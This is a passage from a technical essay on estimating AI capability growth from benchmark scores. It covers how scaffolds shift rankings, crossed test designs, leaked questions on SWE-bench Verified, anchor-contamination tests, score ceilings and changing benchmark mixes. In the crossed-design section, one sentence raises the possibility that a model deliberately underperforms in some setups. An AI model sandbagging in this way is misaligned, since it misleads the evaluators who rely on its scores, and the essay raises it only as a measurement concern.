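*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined whether a change of scaffold affects agents' rankings less than their scores, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. The aim was to save money by running agents on a subset of the tasks. When Ndzomga chose the subset without any data from a given scaffold, the resulting ranking of that scaffold's agents still had a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. Predictions of their absolute scores were much worse, with an R² of 0.65, compared with 0.90 when the data included other agents from the same scaffold.

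The 0.92 comes from comparing an agent's results on some tasks with its results on all tasks, both in the new scaffold. It doesn't show that a model that leads in one scaffold will also lead in another. Hardy and colleagues directly measured how well rankings carry over between scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means that two scaffolds rank the same models identically. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench, with wide intervals. Even at 0.85, two models can switch places between scaffolds, as Opus 4.1 and 4.5 did.

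Changing the scaffold most easily reorders models with similar scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but it deliberately used models with nearly equal scores. Ndzomga argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) supports this with the finding that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. However, that analysis gives each scaffold a single effect for all models, so it averages out differences in how much a scaffold helps each model.

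Estimating a growth rate requires knowing how much better each model is than the last, not just ranking the models correctly. As in the opening example, two testers can agree that every new model beats the last and still disagree by a factor of two or more about the size of the improvement.

The same problem affects forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores from release dates. They extrapolated the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. Their low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 54%, based on 17 models that they had run in one simple scaffold. Their high-elicitation forecast, which added the best results from public leaderboards, was 87%.

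Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates why Pimpale and colleagues needed both. It scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%. They think this is because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for it. If so, the gap between the two forecasts partly measures how much attention a benchmark has received.

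The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified soon proved too low. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 11 points above the forecast for the following January. The comparison is imperfect, since Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages and two million tokens. But a simple scaffold was clearly no longer the handicap it had been for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

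### Gains that move from the scaffold into the weights

One reason is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do. In early agents, an engineer wrote the steps: search the files, make a plan, edit the code, run the tests, and try again after a failure. The scaffold then prompted the model to carry out each step. Developers can now let a model attempt whole tasks with tools and reward it when it succeeds, so that it learns when to plan, test and retry. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes this as a shift from external pipelines to skills that the model has internalised.

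Developers can also train a model on records of good planning. *DCAS* (2026) first found that a good explicit plan helped a coding model in scaffolds it had not been trained on. It then fine-tuned the model on planning records from a stronger one and tested it with and without a planning step. If fine-tuning improves the model's results even without that step, the model has learned to do planning that the scaffold previously had to prompt.

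Suppose an old model scores 40% in a plain scaffold and 60% in one that makes it plan. Its developer trains the next model to plan unprompted, and the new model scores 60% in both. A tester using the plain scaffold correctly measures 0.81 logits of progress, while a tester using the planning scaffold correctly measures none. In the state-space model, 0.81 logits move from the link to capability, although the best available score is still 60%.

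An analyst can also count such a gain twice. Suppose a tester published the old model's 60% from the planning scaffold, then returned to the plain scaffold for the new model. The published score would stay at 60%. If the analyst corrected for the change by adding the 0.81 logits measured on the old model, they would estimate that the new model scores 77% with the planning scaffold, when it actually scores 60%.

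On SWE-bench Verified, much of this transfer seems to have already happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 29 points, or 1.2 logits, from the best public scaffold. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, a difference of 0.4 logits. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap in points, but the gap in logits is smaller too.

Scaffolds still matter despite the transfer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that stronger models absorb the simpler parts of a scaffold and make more ambitious scaffolds possible. A detailed list of instructions becomes unnecessary, but a task too long for the model's context will always need some outside software. Old scaffolds would then help each new generation of models less, and the newest scaffolds would help only new models. That could produce interactions in both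 directions at once, like those in the table of old and new Claude models.

Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite the DCAS research, which found that models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without such training varied far less. Such a skill is in the weights, so it counts towards capability under the definitions used here, but it shows up only in the right setup. *Mint-Agent* (2026), which introduces models built for financial tasks, also notes that a model trained to act as an agent still depends on its scaffold.

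### Running every model in every setup

In a *crossed design*, testers run both old and new models in both old and new setups. For one model of each kind, the expected score is

logit(p) = a + b·M + g·S + i·M·S

M is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, and S is 1 for the new setup and 0 for the old one. In the opening example, the old model's logit in the old setup is a = −0.41. The new model's lead in the old setup is b = 0.41, the old model's gain from the new setup is g = 0.41, and the interaction is i = 0.69.

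Re-testing the old model gives a and g. Combined with the new model's launch score, it also gives the sum of b and i, but not each separately. The re-test estimator therefore counts the whole interaction as capability, which is why its result is 73%. Running the new model in the old setup gives the fourth score needed to separate b from i. If the interaction is close to zero, the two ways of dividing the rise agree. If it is large, the analyst can publish both figures or state which meaning of progress they have chosen.

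The interaction combines four noisy scores, so it is harder to measure than a simple shift. With 484 questions in each cell, its standard error in the example is about 0.19 logits, compared with 0.13 for a re-test. Repeating some of the runs shows how much of the difference is due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses repeated runs on medical tasks to separate the variation in scores due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and differences between runs.

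A single pair of models may also be atypical. For example, the three GPT-5.4 models that CAIS ran in two scaffolds gained between 0.17 and 0.60 logits. The standard error is about 0.13 for their average gain but about 0.26 for a prediction of a fourth model's gain, because models differ in how much they gain. Even if testers re-ran a hundred old models, the standard error of that prediction would not fall much below 0.2. In the state-space model, the analyst can represent this variation with an extra term for each combination of model and setup, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 logits. The analyst can estimate a new model's term only from a test of that model in both setups.

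When there are many models, researchers often calculate each interaction by taking a model's score in one scaffold, subtracting the model's average and the scaffold's average, and adding back the overall average. The result depends on which other models are included. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in each of seven scaffolds, leaving out one other model changed the interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and the scaffold Goose from 4.6 points to 1.9. A direct contrast between old and new models doesn't depend on which other models are included, so it is the better choice for studying progress.

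A model may also deliberately underperform in some setups, and a crossed design would register this as an interaction without revealing the cause.

As with re-tests, adding models helps more than adding questions. Suppose testers have a budget of 2,000 runs and want to know whether new models gain more from a setup change than old ones. They could run one old and one new model on 500 questions in each setup, or four old and four new models on 125 questions each. The sampling noise is the same either way, but if gains vary across models with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the total standard error is about 0.33 with two models and 0.23 with eight.

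## Leaked questions, score ceilings and a changing set of benchmarks

Re-tests and crossed designs measure the effect of changing the setup while the questions stay the same. They don't reveal other changes in the link between capability and score. A newer model may have seen the questions in training, the best models may already answer nearly all of them, or testers may have switched to benchmarks that measure a different skill.

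### Leaked questions

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model would normally solve 60% of a benchmark, but has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions. It would have solved 60% of that tenth anyway, so the leak adds 4 percentage points to its score, or 0.17 logits. For a weaker model that would normally score 20%, the same leak adds 8 points, or 0.44 logits.

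In the state-space model, a leak is an extra term in the score equation:

logit(p) = λ(θ − d) + c + γx

Here x is 1 if the model trained on the questions and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the advantage this gives. A model's x is the same in both runs of a re-test, so γ cancels out and the re-test measures only the change in c. But if newer models are more likely to have trained on the questions, γ will look like progress. A non-zero γ is a case of *differential functioning*, in which a benchmark is easier for one group of models than for another equally capable group.

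Training on similar tasks is harder to classify. Training a model on thousands of bug reports makes it better at fixing bugs, which is a real skill. But if θ stands for general capability, the model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark will rise by more than the increase in θ would predict, and the excess belongs in γ.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems and keeping 500 of them. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

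The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imports a function by a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

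OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Leaks are especially helpful on problems like this because they can reveal what an unfair test will check.

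OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. Its evidence, which covers only recent models, shows that leaks exist but not how many points they add. The fixes were already public when developers trained the 2024 models, and a leak that helps every generation equally raises all scores without changing the trend. OpenAI would have to test older models the same way to find out whether newer ones have memorized more.

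METR compared the benchmark's automated tests with the judgement of four maintainers from three of the software projects, who reviewed patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. After METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the original human fixes, their acceptance rate for the models' patches was still on average 24 points below the automated score. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among record-setting models alone, this difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that scores rose faster than usefulness, and poor code style could explain the difference as easily as leaked questions.

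METR also had maintainers review some patches that the tests had rejected. The maintainers found valid patches for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 kept failing, and maintainers require more than working code.

### Zhu's test of ten anchors

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for differential functioning across many benchmarks. The paper builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, which requires a capability scale. Zhu fitted the scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, using much the same formula as the ECI. Ten anchor benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else, so a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

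The test of an anchor works like this:

1. Group the AI models by the year of their release.
2. Fit the anchor's scores with the same difficulty for every group. Include a term in θ², which lets the curve bend near the ceiling. Otherwise, the flattening of high scores could look like a difference between groups.
3. Fit the scores again, letting the difficulty shift between groups.
4. Flag the anchor if the second fit is better by more than chance would explain.

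Nine anchors had enough data for this test, and six failed: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and ARC (a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI).

Zhu had registered a different test as the primary one. It compares models released before a benchmark was published, which can't have trained on it, with models released afterwards. This tests for leaks more directly, but seven of the anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so they have no earlier group to compare. The other three, WeirdML, the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics test and METR's time horizon, all failed, although WeirdML and OTIS had passed the test by release year. MATH Level 5 is therefore the only anchor that failed neither test, and it passed the release-year test narrowly (p = 0.059).

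With so many failures, leaks are unlikely to be the only cause. Models from different years also differ in how testers prompted them and what their developers trained them to do. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on other benchmarks. A leak should make a benchmark easier for newer models, but Zhu reports p-values without the direction of the shift. Zhu describes the failures as consistent with contamination and notes that the groups differ in more than their exposure.

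### The same ranking with different spacing

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six anchors that had failed. The two versions rank 496 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index changes a great deal:

| | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average capability of models on sale, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.48 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
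| Price gradient (rise in log price per standard deviation of capability) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Yearly fall in quality-adjusted log price | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The price gradient measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. Zhu's index uses it to convert a gain in capability into an equivalent fall in price. With half the gradient, the same gain is worth half as much, so the index falls more slowly. The measured gain in capability hardly changed, so this doesn't mean that AI progress was half as fast as it had seemed.

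The similar gains don't prove that the six anchors were harmless either. Zhu measures the gain in standard deviations of capability across models, so an error that stretched every distance on the scale by the same factor would not affect it. The refit does show that two scales can put the models in the same order but at different distances from each other.

Growth rates depend on those distances. Suppose one scale puts the best models of four successive years at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another puts them at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The ranking and total gain are the same, but growth is constant on the first scale and triples on the second, from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. Zhu's scale ranks models much as the ECI does, with a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but progress could still have accelerated on one scale and not on the other.

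The figures in the table treat each model's estimated capability as exact. Zhu's pre-registered method instead draws 20 plausible values for each model to reflect uncertainty. With that method, the gradient falls only from 0.56 to 0.42. Dropping the anchors then slows the yearly price decline by 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so there may be no effect. A third method, which Zhu added later, again roughly halves the gradient, from 0.82 to 0.43. Zhu doesn't know which method is right. Zhu also notes that the refit can't confirm that the six anchors were contaminated, because the audit selected them, and that the anchors that passed may not be clean.

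### Benchmarks that developers report

If developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, models should look more capable on the benchmarks that developers advertise than on others. To test this, Ho and colleagues chose nine benchmarks from 2024 or later that at least one of eight leading developers had reported publicly, and ten from the same period that none had. They then estimated each model's capability from each set.

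Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year, that equals about 2.6 months of progress, though Ho and colleagues put it at a sixth of a year. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random many times. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on the anchor, so the gap was not statistically significant.

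With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measures the average gap, but only a change in the gap would distort growth. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.24 units over two years, the average could still be 0.12, but tuning would have added 0.12 units a year, about a fifth of the trend, to growth on the reported benchmarks.

This result is compatible with Zhu's, because all six benchmarks that failed Zhu's release-year test date from before 2024, and Ho and colleagues left out benchmarks that old. The older benchmarks may well have leaked more, since they have been public for longer.

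### Leaks that affect every benchmark

Both tests compare benchmarks with one another, so neither can detect a leak that affects them all equally. Such a leak would raise the estimate of capability, as would a general improvement in scaffolds.

If questions leak from most of the benchmarks, the test can flag the clean ones instead. Suppose leaks add 0.5 logits to newer models' scores on six of ten benchmarks that all have a slope of 1 and equal weight. Estimated capability rises by 0.3. Newer models then score 0.2 logits above the prediction on the six leaked benchmarks and 0.3 below it on the four clean ones. The clean benchmarks deviate more, so they could be the first to fail the test, and dropping them would increase the error. The direction of a shift therefore matters, but it can't identify the leaked benchmarks without some reason to think that a particular benchmark is clean.

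Testers can estimate the effect of leaked questions by writing new questions of the same kind after both an old and a new model have finished training, then running both models on the old and new questions. If the new model leads by 1.5 logits on the old questions and by 1.0 on the new ones, leaks probably account for 0.5 logits of its lead. The new questions don't have to be exactly as hard as the old ones, because a difference in difficulty affects both models alike. But this method doesn't detect training on similar tasks, because that would help with the new questions too.

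Writing new questions is expensive, so most benchmarks become only slightly less exposed to leaks. OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks and no model that could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Data on individual questions can reveal leaks that affect only part of a benchmark. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU's questions twice, once from 99 early models and once from 606 more recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, but it would have been 0.97 if they had differed only through estimation error. The paper also found that between 30% and 45% of the questions favoured one model family over another at equal overall ability. Many of these differences may cancel out in the total score. But if a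 group of questions has become much easier for newer models while similar questions have not, a leak is a likely explanation.

### Scores near 100%

On a benchmark with 500 questions, 498 correct answers give a logit of 5.5 and 499 give 6.2. One lucky answer therefore raises the logit about as much as an improvement from 50% to 67% does. At 99%, the sampling error is about 0.45 logits, five times the error at 50%.

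Zhu's scale assumes a standard deviation of 0.449 logits for every score, which gives too much weight to scores close to the ceiling. To avoid infinite logits, Zhu also moved 89 scores of exactly 0% or 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points. Moving them by half as much barely changed the price index, although it raises the logit of every perfect score by 0.7. The index averages over many models, so a trend through a few record scores would be more sensitive to the size of this adjustment.

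An analyst can avoid the adjustment by modelling the number of correct answers, as the moose model does with sightings. A perfect score then means only that capability is above some level, and the estimate of how far above comes mostly from the state equation.

Ceilings are a common problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined sixty benchmarks. Nearly half were saturated, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a separate study of a leaderboard. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

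### A maximum below 100%

Faulty questions can put the real ceiling well below 100%. The 59.4% of audited problems with serious faults come to 82 problems, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The next table shows what happens if capability grows by exactly one logit a year on the sound problems:

| Year | Success on sound problems | Published score | Logit of published score | Apparent growth |
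|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 41.8% | −0.33 | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 61.1% | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 82.1% | 1.52 | 0.16 |

Progress seems to slow almost to a stop as scores near a ceiling below 100%, even if the true rate of progress is constant. If the maximum achievable score u is known, replacing log(p/(1 − p)) with log(p/(u − p)), where p is the score, restores the steady growth. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at low scores, since guessing among four options gives 25% on average.

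Leaks can make this correction badly wrong. When the score rises from 74.9% to 80.9%, the ordinary logit rises by 0.35. With a maximum of 83.6%, the corrected logit rises by 1.25, which implies more than three times as much progress. But if the later model passed 31 of the faulty problems from memory and the earlier one passed none, both models solved between 89% and 90% of the sound problems, and there was no progress. The two published scores are consistent with both explanations. The figure of 31 is only an illustration, taken from the number of nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved.

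Analysts could try to estimate the maximum from the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to record scores and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU, based on seven records, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, based on eight. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the same method gave an impossible ceiling of 104%, which shows that a few records are weak evidence of the maximum.

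Inspecting the questions is more reliable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) used the answers of 72 recent models to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. For each question, it calculated the correlation between answering correctly and doing well on the rest of the benchmark. If the correlation is near zero or negative, strong models do no better on that question than weak ones, so its answer key may be wrong. The correlation is undefined for questions that every model fails, so finding those takes a manual audit like OpenAI's.

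### When θ changes its meaning

For years, most benchmarks consisted of short-answer questions, but many newer ones give an AI model tools and a long task. Using a single θ assumes that both kinds measure the same capability. If the two kinds depend on partly different skills, replacing one with the other changes what θ measures.

Suppose skill at answering questions grows by 0.3 logits a year and skill at agent tasks by 1.0, both at a constant rate. An index that gives agent tasks 10% of the weight grows by 0.37 a year. When their weight reaches 70%, the index grows by 0.79 a year, more than twice as fast, although neither skill has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that dropping benchmarks at random hardly changed their growth rate, but random dropping leaves the mix of old and new kinds about the same, so it doesn't test whether a changing mix affects growth.

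The severity of the problem depends on how closely the skills move together. Zhu's leaderboard study analysed scores that one company measured with the same harness, covering 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and a single component explained 79% of the variance among them. Four benchmarks that imitate paid work or agent tasks did not form a separate dimension. However, three dimensions predicted left-out benchmarks slightly better than one with linear methods, though not with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore summarises these models well but probably loses some information.

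Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer examined 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed the trend over time.

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks. The main component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on. He suggests that reasoning models made capability more specialised, but acknowledges that the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four. Score ceilings could also explain the drop. When all the models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Krakauer calls the changing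 set of informative benchmarks a "moving battery" and warns that it complicates comparisons over time.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 4,000 open models scored on six benchmarks. A strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark described the scores best, and the paper rejected both a single dimension and six independent ones. Of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard, only one stayed in the top 1% when ranked by the general factor alone, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. Many models in the sample are variants of the same few originals, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

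Some of the smaller factors depended strongly on training choices. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but slightly lower on the general factor. If that benchmark had enough weight in an index with a single θ, wider use of such tuning would count as general progress.

With enough data, an analyst can give each kind of task its own θ and allow these θs to be correlated. Growth in each θ then has a stable meaning, but each needs its own anchors. A simpler solution is to keep the weights of the task types fixed over time and publish growth under several choices of weights.

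### Checks on a fitted scale

Most of these problems leave traces in the *residuals*, the differences between the actual scores and those the formula predicts. An analyst can average the residuals by benchmark and release year and look for patterns:

| Problem | Pattern in the residuals | Further check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks on some benchmarks | Newer models beat the prediction on some benchmarks and miss it on others | Refit without the suspect anchors; write fresh questions | A leak common to all benchmarks leaves no pattern |
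| Scores near 100% | Large scatter in logits among the best models | Model the number of correct answers | Capability above the ceiling remains unknown |
| A maximum below 100% | The best models fall short of the prediction | Audit failed questions; add a maximum to the formula | Memorised answers hide the true maximum |
| A changing mix | Benchmarks of the same kind deviate together | Fit a separate θ for each kind; hold the mix fixed | Few benchmarks stay informative long enough |

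The first and third patterns are easy to confuse because newer models are usually also the best ones. Small models can help tell them apart. If a new small model is about as capable as a flagship from two years earlier, a low maximum affects both equally, but a recent leak helps only the new one. A leak and a low maximum on the same benchmark can also cancel out, so the residuals look normal.

Zhu's measure of saturation also doesn't account for score ceilings below 100%. It counts a benchmark as saturated once at least half of the top tenth of models score within five points of 100%. By that rule, three of the 64 benchmarks are saturated: HellaSwag, MATH Level 5 and OTIS. A benchmark with a true maximum of 84% would never qualify, even if every model had reached that score.

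After refitting without the suspect anchors, the analyst should compare growth rates and any acceleration, because the ranking may barely change. Dropping anchors weakens the connection between old and new models, which can change the growth rate even if all the anchors were sound. If six of ten anchors are suspect, there are 210 ways to drop six. If dropping the suspect six changes the growth rate more than nearly all the other choices do, the suspect anchors probably differ from the rest.
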